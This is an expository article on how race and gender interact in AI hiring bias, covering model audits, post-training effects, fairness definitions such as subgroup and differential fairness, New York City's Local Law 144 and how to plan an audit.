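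|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived masculinity | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Points lost | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The race gap is now +2 among women and −2 among men, much like GPT-3.5's pattern, although the model does not treat Black men as a separate category.

*Intersectional Invisibility* (Purdie-Vaughns and Eibach, 2008) argues that people picture a typical member of a minority as a man and a typical woman as White. Black women therefore seem atypical of both groups, and others tend to overlook them. This can harm them, as it did in the General Motors case, but it can also shield them from stereotypes mainly about Black men.

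The subordinate male target hypothesis holds that dominant groups direct their harshest racial discrimination at the men of subordinate groups, whom they treat as rivals or threats. Hudson, Myer and Berney (2024), in *Stereotyping, prejudice, and discrimination at the intersection of race and gender*, list a 2018 paper on this hypothesis by Sidanius and colleagues among the main psychological models of how race and gender combine.

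The theories make different predictions:

| | Black men | Black women | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered racial stereotypes | Lose if they seem too masculine for the job | Gain if the job calls for more masculinity than people expect of women | The reverse for Asian men and women |
| Intersectional invisibility | Full race penalty | Weaker effects of both race and gender | Weaker effects for women of every minority |
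| Subordinate male target | Largest race penalty | Little or no race penalty | Larger penalty for men in every subordinate group |

None of these explanations fits all the audits. Gendered stereotypes can explain why GPT-4o-mini rated Chinese boys above White boys as future CEOs but Chinese girls below White girls. They do not explain why Hispanic girls also lost more than Hispanic boys on that question. The ideal level of masculinity should vary by job, but An, Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3.5's scores for jobs that usually employ many women and jobs that usually employ few.

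Invisibility explains only part of GPT-3.5's result. If the model ignored a Black woman's race and responded only to her gender, she would score the same as a White woman, 0.223 points above White men. Black women actually scored 0.379 points above White men. Their 0.156-point lead over White women needs another explanation, although it is one of the less certain parts of the result.

The subordinate male target hypothesis fits GPT-3.5's penalty for Black men and the low acceptance rates for Hispanic men in the email experiment. It does not fit GPT-4o-mini's CEO ratings, in which girls of all four other ethnic groups fell further behind White students than boys did. The hypothesis attributes discrimination to rivalry between groups of men, and a language model belongs to no such group, so it could apply to a model only indirectly, if the text the model learned from reflects human hostility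 towards minority men.

### Do human employers show the same pattern?

Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment on employers found a race gap in callback rates of about three percentage points for both men and women. If models copy employers, the gap should have been larger among men, though the experiment was too small to rule out that it differs moderately by gender.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They randomised the applicants' race, gender, age and other characteristics. Employers contacted 24% of applicants overall, and Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average. These main results are separate for race and gender, so they do not show whether gender changes the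 race gap.

The experiment is large enough to show whether the racial gap in contact rates differs by gender. The contact rate and sample size imply a standard error of roughly 0.6 percentage points for the interaction, which is the difference between the racial gap among men and the gap among women. If employers penalised only Black men, the average gap of 2.1 points would come from a gap of 4.2 among men and none among women, and the interaction would be about seven times its standard error.

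An average across all employers could still hide an interaction between race and gender, if it ran in opposite directions at different companies. The average gender gap was near zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points between companies. Apparel stores tended to favour women, while wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men. Kline and colleagues could confidently identify only one company that discriminated against men, an apparel retailer, and it also discriminated against Black applicants. Black men probably fared worst there, but separate penalties for race and gender would be enough to cause that without an interaction.

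Research on human employers has not established an interaction between race and gender that models could copy. The race gap in models also runs in the opposite direction from the gap among employers. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares language models with a review of 169 experiments on employers. Employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than White applicants, but models selected Black applicants about 9% more often than White applicants.

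### From text to a score

A stereotype can affect a model's scores even if the training data contain no hiring decisions for it to imitate. During its first stage of training, a model learns to predict missing or upcoming words, and it represents each word as a vector. Names that appear in similar contexts acquire similar vectors. When the model reads a résumé, it combines the name's vector with information from the surrounding text. If "Jamal" has appeared more often than "Greg" near words about crime or sport, that difference can slightly change the probability that the model scores the résumé 80 instead of 85.

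Embedding association tests measure the first part of this process. Take a word w, a set of attribute words A, such as "competent" and "skilled", and an opposite set B. The word's association is

s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

where a and b run through the words in A and B. The effect size d is the average s for one group's names minus the average for another's, divided by the standard deviation of s across all the names. To test for an interaction, a researcher would compare the racial difference among men's names with the one among women's.

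Early intersectional tests usually compared groups that differed in both race and gender. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) found that differences between White men and Black women were generally larger than differences based on race or gender alone. Guo and Caliskan improved the method in 2021 by measuring associations across many sentences, since a word's vector changes with its context, and also found some of the strongest biases for women of minority groups. But separate racial and gender biases would produce the same rankings when added together, so these results don't show that gender changes racial bias.

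*Marked Personas* (2023) identified words that distinguish an OpenAI model's descriptions of each group. The list for Black women includes "beautiful", "resilient" and "strength", but all three also appear on the list for Black people in general, so these words alone don't show that the model stereotypes Black women differently because of their gender.

*Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) covered far more groups. The researchers combined 400 first names from 20 ethnicities and two genders with 730 descriptions, and measured how predictable each resulting sentence was to a model. Llama 3 linked "terrorist" to Arab men and "refugee" to Arab women. It linked "macho" to Hispanic men, and "good at math" and "quiet" to Chinese women.

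These examples match stereotypes known from research on people, which makes them more convincing than the total count. Siddique and colleagues found a significant link for 20% of the descriptions, but with 40 groups and a 1% threshold, independent random scores would link about a third of them to at least one group. The study has no African American group, so it cannot directly explain the hiring results. But it suggests that associations affect a model's answers, because the same stereotypes appeared when models wrote character profiles from the names.

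Bao and Gries come closest to testing the interaction itself. They gave 12 BERT models, an older type that fills in blanks, sentences such as "Most ___ men are masculine", and compared the probabilities of "Asian" and "Black". Positive numbers in the table mean that the models associated the trait more with Asian people, in standard deviations:

| Trait | Men | Women | Difference (women − men) |
|---|---|---|---|
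| Masculine | −0.46 | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Trustworthy | −0.27 | −0.05 | +0.22 |
| Capable | +0.27 | +0.40 | +0.13 |
| Assertive | −0.25 | −0.23 | +0.02 |
| Muscular | −0.22 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| Friendly | +0.40 | +0.37 | −0.03 |

The published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.085 for each difference. The first two differences therefore indicate real interactions, while the other four could be due to chance. Text carries racial stereotypes that depend on gender, but the four traits with uncertain differences include capability and assertiveness, which should matter most in hiring. Trustworthiness could matter too, but the models rated Black men as more trustworthy than Asian men. The study has no White comparison group, so it cannot show whether Black men are at a disadvantage.

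In newer work that measured associations and scores in the same models, Kitahara and Yamaguchi found strong gender associations in embeddings (d between 1.01 and 1.45), consistent with the models' recruiter scores. This agreement covers only gender, and the associations and scores could have a common cause. To show that a gendered racial stereotype changes a score, researchers would have to weaken the association inside a model and check whether the interaction between race and gender in its scores shrinks.

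### Can post-training create an interaction?

Developers often train models to avoid sexism and racism, and might teach the two lessons through separate examples. It is tempting to conclude that Black women benefit twice while Black men benefit once. That would affect the ranking of the groups, but it would not create an interaction, as these invented scores show:

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Interaction |
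|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 70 | 64 | 66 | 60 | 0 |
| +7 for women, +1 for Black applicants | 70 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 0 |
| +7 for women, +6 for Black women only | 70 | 64 | 73 | 73 | +6 |

In the second row, the correction is much stronger for gender than for race. Black men now rank last, but the race gap is −5 for both genders. GPT-3.5's pattern requires something like the third row, where the correction for race works only for women. This could happen if the training examples about racism mostly featured women, or if developers treated negative statements about Black men as less clearly racist.

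Comparing a base model, which has completed only the first stage of training, with its post-trained version can test whether post-training affects a model's bias. Wang and colleagues compared ten such pairs by having each model choose between two applicants for jobs in 177 occupations. Every résumé stated the applicant's race, gender and disability status. Post-training made the models' preferences for women and for Black applicants about five times as strong.

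Much of that increase may reflect more decisive choices in general, since post-training also made education, experience and other qualifications count 3.4 to 4.5 times as much. A base model that chooses almost at random will show little bias of any kind.

The two preferences simply added up. Wang and colleagues measured the interaction on the scale of log odds, across nine base models and 20 post-trained ones:

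| | Race gap, men | Race gap, women | Interaction (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | +0.024 | +0.023 | −0.001 (0.009) |
| Post-trained models | +0.093 | +0.076 | −0.017 (0.012) |

In the post-trained models, a Black applicant's odds of selection were about 10% higher than a White applicant's among men and 8% higher among women. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about −0.040 to +0.007, so any average effect in GPT-3.5's direction is probably very small. But these are averages across models, so opposite interactions in different models could cancel out.

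Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, report each model separately. They tested base and post-trained versions of ten open models on 76 occupations and signalled race and gender through names. Here are the race gaps in callback rates for six of the models, in percentage points, among applicants aged 22 to 35. Asterisks mark interactions that are significant at the 5% level:

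| Model | Base: men | Base: women | Base: interaction | Post-trained: men | Post-trained: women | Post-trained: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 | −2 | −12 | −10* | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 | −5 | −10 | −5* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 4 | +8 | +3 | −5* | +6 | +4 | −2* |
| Ernie 4.5 | +3 | +3 | 0 | +3 | −1 | −4* |
| Ministral 3 | −1 | +3 | +4* | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +4 | +3* |

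Post-training reduced most of the interactions. Across all ten models, their average absolute size fell from 3.4 points to 1.6. The average interaction went from −2.4 to −0.4, so post-training mostly removed a larger disadvantage, or a smaller advantage, for Black women. Only Qwen 3.5 acquired a significant interaction in the same direction as GPT-3.5's. Ministral 3 had one before post-training, which shows that a model can learn such a pattern from text alone.

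The largest interaction, in Granite 4, is probably weak evidence about stereotypes of workers. Applicants' skills had almost no effect on the base version's choices, so the names had an unusually large influence. After post-training, skills mattered a great deal and the interaction disappeared. The choice of names could also have contributed. Bone and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because there were about 500 full names per group, but those names share only 19 first names, and the standard errors do not account for differences between first names.

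The two studies found different average effects of post-training. Bone and colleagues found that it raised callbacks by only 1.5 points for Black applicants and 1.1 for women, and that the shift for Black applicants came almost entirely from two models. Wang and colleagues may have found larger effects because they used stated labels, which directly evoke what a model has learned about discrimination. Gao and colleagues also credit post-training with reversing the preference for White names, but they compared different releases rather than base and post-trained versions of the same model.

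Other research suggests that post-training mainly adds a general shift on top of existing stereotypes. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed models through three stages of post-training. When a story did not specify a worker's gender, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after the first stage and 3.1 times after the last, but the base model's stereotypes about occupations remained. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), post-training generally raised the expertise scores models gave people but did not much change how they ranked demographic groups.

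There is little sign that developers neglect race in favour of gender. Wang and colleagues examined 110,295 safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a model with public training data. Gender appeared in 5.8% of them and race in 5.1%, but examples about how people perceive or treat a group concerned race slightly more often than gender. To test the explanation in the third row of the invented table, researchers would have to count how many of the race examples concern men and how many concern women. Neither study tested GPT-3.5, so post-training could still explain its result.

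### Does a model consider only one identity?

Hudson and colleagues describe another theory, the lens-based model, in which people usually see a person through one identity at a time. Someone might see a Latina mainly as a woman in a conversation about raising children, and mainly as Latino in another setting. The theory could explain why Black women escaped the usual backlash against assertive women in some experiments, while in others people punished them doubly for failing as leaders.

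Language models do something similar when they imitate people. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) asked eight models to predict how groups of Americans would answer survey questions, and compared the predictions with real answers from 15 surveys. They first measured each model's error for single identities, such as Black respondents and Republicans. If a model used both identities to imitate Black Republicans, its error should resemble the sum of those two errors, but if it used only one, its error should resemble the error for that identity.

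A single identity matched the models' answers better than the sum of the identities did in 75–82% of cases, including 79% for GPT-5.5 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Because chance affects this comparison, Rennard and Xypolopoulos calculated that GPT-4o-mini would score 40% if it always added the identities and 84% if it always dropped one. Its actual score was 78%, much closer to the second figure. The opinions of real groups, by contrast, were close to the sum of the differences associated with each identity.

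The models kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than the survey data justified and religion 5.0 points less often, but they kept gender 12.5 points more often. GPT-4o-mini tended to drop "Black" and keep "White". Post-training did not cause most of this, since the base model of Llama 3.1 8B already had a shortfall of 10.8 points for race, and post-training changed it by only 0.6 points.

Dropping an identity would not necessarily create an interaction in hiring scores. Suppose a model considers either race or gender for each applicant, and considers race with probability p. Let G be the difference in score between women and men when it considers gender. The average gender gap is then (1 − p)G. If p is the same for Black and White applicants, so is the gender gap, and the interaction is zero. If p differs, the interaction is

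(p for White applicants − p for Black applicants) × G

A model that ignores "Black" more often than "White" and favours women would therefore have a positive interaction, as GPT-3.5 did. Its gender gap was 0.682 points among Black applicants and 0.223 among White applicants. This explanation could account for that difference if, for example, the model considered gender for about 75% of Black applicants and 25% of White applicants.

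Wang and colleagues' results count against this in newer models. Their résumés stated race and gender side by side, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos's prompts did, but the advantage for women was slightly smaller among Black applicants than among White ones. Evaluation also differs from imitation, because a model has to predict what Black women think in order to imitate them, but it can evaluate a Black woman's résumé mostly on her qualifications. In audits that use names, a name such as Lakisha signals race and gender at once, so the model does not have two separate labels and cannot simply ignore one.

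## Which groups should an audit compare?

An audit can find disparities only between the groups it compares. Broad groups can hide a disparity, as a single "Asian" category would have done for Chinese and Thai students. Narrower groups reveal more disparities, but each contains fewer people, so the auditor has less data on each one.

Suppose an employer's software screens 10,000 applicants, selects half of them and treats every group identically. An auditor first compares two genders, then adds four racial groups, three age bands and whether the applicant has a disability. If all the groups are equally large, the results look like this:

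| Attributes | Groups | People in each | Standard error of each selection rate | Lowest rate ÷ highest rate, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 5,000 | 0.7 points | 0.98 |
| Gender, race | 8 | 1,250 | 1.4 points | 0.92 |
| Gender, race, age | 24 | 417 | 2.4 points | 0.83 |
| Gender, race, age, disability | 48 | 208 | 3.5 points | 0.73 |

The last column gives the ratio that chance alone typically produces. It falls as the number of groups grows because each rate becomes less certain and a longer list is more likely to include an extreme result. With 48 groups, the lowest selection rate is typically 73% of the highest, even though the software has no bias. US regulators often treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination, a guideline called the four-fifths rule. Real groups also differ in size, which makes the estimates for the smallest ones even less reliable.

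The number of interactions also grows. With r racial groups and g genders, there are (r − 1)(g − 1) interactions, so two races and two genders give one, and four races and three genders give six.

Having too few people in a group is mainly a problem for audits of real applicants' records. In an audit experiment, the auditor can give the model as many résumés as each group needs. But each group also needs enough names. And 48 groups allow 1,128 pairwise comparisons, so the auditor needs to correct for multiple tests.

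### Fairness gerrymandering

Separate audits of race and gender can miss discrimination against groups defined by both. Suppose a population has equal numbers of Black men, White men, Black women and White women, and a program accepts every Black man and every White woman but rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so neither audit finds a disparity. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to explain what it calls fairness gerrymandering. The term comes from the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though a program can also produce such a pattern by accident.

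An auditor cannot solve the problem by demanding equal treatment for every conceivable group. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any program that makes mistakes is unfair to the group consisting of the people it misjudged. They therefore consider only groups that an auditor can define by protected attributes, such as women, or Black women over 40. A program has subgroup fairness if every group on the list meets this condition:

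group's share of the population × |group's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ

Here γ is the largest violation the auditor will tolerate. In the example, each of the four intersectional groups scores 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, while men, women, Black people and White people all score 0. Multiplying by the population share gives little weight to very small groups, whose acceptance rates are hard to estimate.

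The worst-treated group is hard to find when an audit covers many attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that no efficient method can always find it. They also show that the search is equivalent to a prediction problem. If a rule can predict the program's decisions from protected attributes alone, the people it picks out form a group that the program treats differently. Ordinary prediction methods can therefore often find such groups in practice. Kearns and colleagues used them on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. An audit of only race and gender can check every group directly because there are so few.

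### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object to weighting violations by a group's share of the population because this gives small minorities the least protection. Suppose a program accepts 80% of one group and 10% of another. If each group makes up half the population, the violation for the second group is 0.175. If the second group makes up only 1%, its violation falls to 0.007, even though both acceptance rates are the same as before.

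Their alternative, differential fairness, compares every intersectional group with every other and ignores their sizes:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | group i) / P(outcome | group j) ≤ e^ε

This has to hold for every pair of groups and for each possible outcome. The smallest ε that works is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio, so 0 means equal rates. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of 0.223. In the previous example, ε is ln(80/10) ≈ 2.08, whatever the size of the minority.

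The definition can be stricter than the four-fifths rule because it also covers rejections. If a program accepts 95% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is about 0.95, which passes easily. But the second group's rejection rate is twice the first group's, so ε is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Limiting ε for the narrowest groups automatically limits it for the broader ones. The acceptance rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women, White women and all other women, so it cannot lie outside their range. The reverse does not hold, as Foulds and colleagues show with an example about university admissions:

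| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 93.1% (81 of 87) | 86.7% (234 of 270) | 88.2% |
| Race 2 | 73.0% (192 of 263) | 68.8% (55 of 80) | 72.0% |
| Both races | 78.0% | 82.6% | |

Within each race, gender A has the higher admission rate, but overall it has the lower one, because three-quarters of its applicants belong to race 2, which has a lower admission rate than race 1. An auditor who compared only genders would conclude that the university disadvantages gender A. ε is 0.23 for gender, 0.87 for race and 1.51 for the four combined groups. This kind of reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can occur in real records but not in an experiment that uses the same résumés in equal numbers for all four groups.

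### Disparity is not interaction

Both definitions measure how unequal the groups' outcomes are, not whether gender changes the race gap. Three invented programs show the difference. White men and White women each make up 40% of applicants, and Black men and Black women each make up 10%:

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Interaction | γ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
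| Program 1 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 0 | 0.028 | 0.405 |
| Program 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | −20 | 0.018 | 0.405 |
| Program 3 | 52% | 50% | 50% | 52% | +4 | 0.004 | 0.041 |

Program 1 has separate penalties for race and gender that add up. Program 2 penalises only Black women. They have the same ε because their highest and lowest rates are the same. Program 1 scores worse on subgroup fairness because White men are a large group and their rate is 7 points above the average. Program 3 has hardly any disparity, but its race gap reverses between men and women.

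An auditor has reasons to measure both the disparity and the interaction. The disparity shows who is worst off and by how much, which matters most to applicants and regulators. The interaction shows whether separate audits of race and gender could have predicted that result, and helps explain its cause. An auditor who measured only the interaction would find nothing in program 1, even though Black women's acceptance rate is 20 points below White men's, and one who measured only ε could not tell program 1 from program 2.

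### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires some employers to publish the figures for combined groups. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs) for hiring or promotion. Since July 2023, employers that use one have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use it.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. Under the rules of the City of New York, the audit must do this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The rules include a sample table with 14 combined groups, five of which are:

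| | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 215 of 412 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| White women | 197 of 385 | 51.2% | 0.981 |
| Black women | 75 of 164 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The law does not require audits to calculate the interaction, but anyone can do so from such a table. The gap between Black and White applicants is −10.1 points among men and −5.4 among women, so the interaction, the women's gap minus the men's, is +4.7 points. Its standard error is 6.2 points, so even an audit of more than 2,500 applicants could not show whether gender changes the race gap.

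The ratio for Native American women is below 0.8, but it depends on very few people. If the tool had selected one more of the 17, the ratio would have been 0.90. Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, propose several ways to handle such small groups. The simplest is smoothing, which adds imaginary people to every group:

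smoothed rate = (selected + α) / (applicants + α + β)

With α = β = 5, the rate for Native American women becomes 12/27 = 44.4%, and their ratio to White men rises to 0.85. Smoothing makes the estimate less erratic, but also makes it depend partly on how many imaginary people the auditor adds. Morina and colleagues also estimate a range of plausible values, either by repeatedly resampling the data or with a Bayesian model.

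The city lets auditors omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. In the sample table, an auditor could omit the ratios of three of the 14 combined groups, all three Native American or Pacific Islander.

A group's share of the applicants is a poor test of whether its results are reliable, however. In an audit of a million applicants, the rule would let an auditor omit a group of 19,000. Another sample table in the same rules covers only 168 applicants and includes ratios for groups of four. Three of the four Pacific Islander men scored above the median, so their group ties for the highest rate, which is the benchmark for all the other groups.

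The law sets no minimum ratio. The *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states that employers do not have to take any specific action based on the results.

The evidence suggests that compliance is low. *Null Compliance* (2024) found published audit reports at only 18 of 391 employers. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to their software. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one.

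### Combined claims in court

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish figures, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 largely determines whether someone can sue over a disparity that affects only Black women or only Black men. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a federal appeals court held that discrimination against Black women can exist even when an employer does not discriminate against Black men or White women. That holding contradicts the trial court's reasoning in the General Motors case. The appeals court in *Lam* took a similar view to *Jefferies* in 1994.

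Courts have disagreed about how many attributes a claim can combine. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal trial court accepted claims by Black women but limited such claims to two attributes, because it feared that the number of protected groups would multiply. In *Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk Gaming* (2020), an appeals court let women over 40 bring a Title VII claim based on sex and age together, although Title VII does not cover age. Combinations of race and sex therefore have a firmer legal basis than combinations of three or more attributes, which is one reason for an audit to start with race and sex.

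### Four million applications

How an auditor pools the data can matter as much as the list of groups. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million real applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened them all. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. A classifier trained on the play of at least 50 current employees then either recommended each applicant or did not. The tool was not a language model.

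Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues also examined each position separately and flagged those with a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. They found such disparities against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. Black applicants sent about 26% of their applications to positions with such a disparity against them.

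Pooling data can hide such disparities, just as averaging across occupations can hide a gender gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The sample audit in New York City's rules combines data from several employers, so it could hide the same pattern. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure disparities separately for each position.

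This level of detail again leaves fewer people in each comparison. Bommasani and colleagues included only positions for which at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 positions in the analysis of Black applicants. About 60% of all applicants had not reported their race.

An appendix crosses race with gender:

| | Recommended, men | Recommended, women | Positions with a disparity, men | Positions with a disparity, women |
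|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 58.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 56.7% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Asian | 54.1% | 51.9% | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| Black | 52.0% | 53.0% | 9.7% | 8.5% |

The gap between Black and White applicants is −6.3 points among men and −5.2 among women, an interaction of +1.1. For Asian applicants, the gaps are −4.2 and −6.3, an interaction of −2.1. Gender therefore changes both gaps modestly, in opposite directions. But these figures pool all the positions, and pooling could hide larger interactions, as it hid the racial disparities. Like Wilson and Caliskan's counts of significant tests, the counts of positions do not measure the interaction.

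Crossing race with gender also lowered the impact ratio of every group. The average ratio was 0.962 for White applicants overall, but 0.922 for White men and 0.908 for White women. For Black applicants, it fell from 0.839 to 0.808 for men and 0.803 for women. The tool's decisions had not changed, but each group's rate was now compared with the highest rate among more groups. A fixed threshold of 0.8 therefore becomes harder to meet as an auditor adds groups.

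A ratio below 0.8 can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The future of this kind of evidence is also uncertain because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, a 2025 executive order put disparate-impact liability under scrutiny. Employers can be liable in this way for practices that disadvantage a group, even if they did not intend to discriminate. The order does not repeal Title VII or change New York City's law.

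### Benchmarks that combine attributes

People who build general fairness benchmarks for language models also have to choose which groups to compare. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) created ComFair, a benchmark with 479,066 test items, by adding attributes to items from older tests. For example, "female employee" becomes "older female employee", while the event and the correct answer stay the same. In the benchmark's four tasks, models identify biased text, choose the least biased of several options, continue a passage and take part in a conversation.

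For tasks with a correct answer, ComFair measures two kinds of change when a new attribute is added. Aggravation is the share of right answers that become wrong, and masking is the share of wrong answers that become right. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly. If the new attribute makes 45 right answers wrong and 45 wrong answers right, aggravation is 5% and masking is 45%, but accuracy stays at 90%. Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of change in ten models, even where average accuracy barely changed. How the models ranked also depended on which attributes the items combined, so a model that looks fairest on single attributes may not look fairest on combinations.

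This comparison does not isolate an interaction, which would also require the versions "employee" and "older employee".

In the other 2026 benchmark study, Boufaied and colleagues found that the direction of a result can depend on which attributes are combined. They gave six models questions from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) that combined race with either gender or socioeconomic status. When the text contained enough information to answer, models were more accurate on the race and socioeconomic status questions if the right answer matched a stereotype. On the race and gender questions, five of the six were more accurate if the right answer contradicted a stereotype. An auditor who tested only one combination could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

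When the text did not contain enough information, the models mostly gave the correct answer, "unknown", which left few answers to compare between groups. If a model answers "unknown" to 980 of 1,000 questions, only 20 answers remain to divide among all the intersectional groups. A small measured disparity is then weak evidence of how the model would treat people when a task forces it to choose.

### More than two genders

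Most audits compare two genders. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models: When ChatGPT Becomes a Hiring Manager* is an exception. It tested seven models, all now several generations old, on 120 real résumés. The résumés carried 25 gender-neutral names, and each name appeared with "she/her", "he/him" and "they/them" pronouns.

The results for non-binary applicants were unclear. The models generally rated them as more qualified than men or women, but were not consistently more or less willing to hire them than men. The smallest Llama 2 model and Mistral recommended higher pay for men than for non-binary applicants, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a larger Llama 2 model did the reverse. The study suggests that the models may not have understood what "they/them" meant on a résumé. It did not vary race, so it cannot show whether the race gap differs for non-binary applicants.

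Records of real applicants are unlikely to show how a model treats non-binary people, because they include so few. In the pymetrics data, 0.07% of applicants, or roughly 2,400 people, gave their gender as "other", fewer than two per position. New York City's sample tables list only men and women, and the 2% rule would usually allow an auditor to omit a separate non-binary group. In an experiment, an auditor can create as many non-binary applicants as needed, but should first check how the model interprets the pronouns used to signal their gender.

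### Choosing groups before seeing the data

An auditor who chooses groups after seeing the results can hide a disparity by merging a disadvantaged group with a more successful one, or find a false one by searching through dozens of small groups. A written plan guards against both. It could follow these steps:

1. Define the decision. The auditor states the job, the outcome and any cutoff, and keeps positions separate unless there is a good reason to expect similar treatment across them.

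2. Give a reason for every group. The combinations of race and sex that the law recognises are a sensible start. The auditor then adds groups that earlier audits or theories suggest a model may treat differently, and splits a broad category if its members are likely to fare differently. Non-binary and multiracial people should have their own categories, even if the audit can report only how many there were.

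3. Check the size of each group. When selection rates are near 50%, an auditor needs about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between two groups. An interaction of the same size takes about 780 in each of four groups. With only 30 people in a group, the gap would have to be about 25 points, even if the comparison group were very large.

4. Decide how to handle groups that are too small. Collecting data on the same position for longer is better than merging positions, provided that the tool has not changed. If that is impossible, the auditor can run an experiment or merge groups with a stated justification. A result for a merged group is not evidence that its members fare equally well, so the audit should still publish each original group's size and selection rate, with a margin of error.

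5. Choose a few main comparisons. For two races and two genders, these could be the race gap among men, the race gap among women and the interaction. The auditor can search the remaining groups for unexpected disparities, but should confirm any finding with new data.

6. Publish the plan before running the audit, and the results for every group afterwards. If the auditor has to change the list of groups along the way, the report should include the original list and the reason for the change.

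## What should a correction aim at, and does it help every group?

Once an audit has found a disparity, someone has to decide what to change. The simplest correction cancels the average race gap, and GPT-3.5's résumé scores show how poorly that works when gender changes the gap. The model's race gap was −0.303 points among men and +0.156 among women, an average of −0.074. Suppose a developer adds 0.074 points to every Black applicant's score, and later also takes 0.45 points off every woman's score to cancel the average gender gap. The scores below are relative to White men:

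| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Race gap, men | Race gap, women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0 | −0.30 | +0.22 | +0.38 | −0.30 | +0.16 | +0.46 |
| Race gap cancelled | 0 | −0.23 | +0.22 | +0.45 | −0.23 | +0.23 | +0.46 |
| Race and gender gaps cancelled | 0 | −0.23 | −0.23 | 0 | −0.23 | +0.23 | +0.46 |

Cancelling the overall race gap still leaves Black men 0.23 points behind White men, about three-quarters of the original gap, and widens Black women's lead over White women from 0.16 to 0.23. An auditor who compares only races would find no bias. If the gender gap is cancelled too, Black men and White women tie for last place, and an auditor who checks race and gender separately would still find no bias.

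The interaction never changes because the corrections drop out of it. If a developer adds a to every Black applicant's score and b to every woman's, the interaction is

[(Black women + a + b) − (White women + b)] − [(Black men + a) − White men]

and both a and b cancel. Put another way, if R is the average race gap and I the interaction, the gap is R − I/2 among men and R + I/2 among women. Setting R to zero leaves a gap of I/2 for each gender, in opposite directions.

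The average race gap also depends on the share of applicants who are women. If women made up 66% of the applicants of each race, the gap in the original scores would be about zero (0.34 × −0.303 + 0.66 × 0.156). A developer who relied on that figure would correct nothing, and Black men would still score 0.303 points lower than white men.

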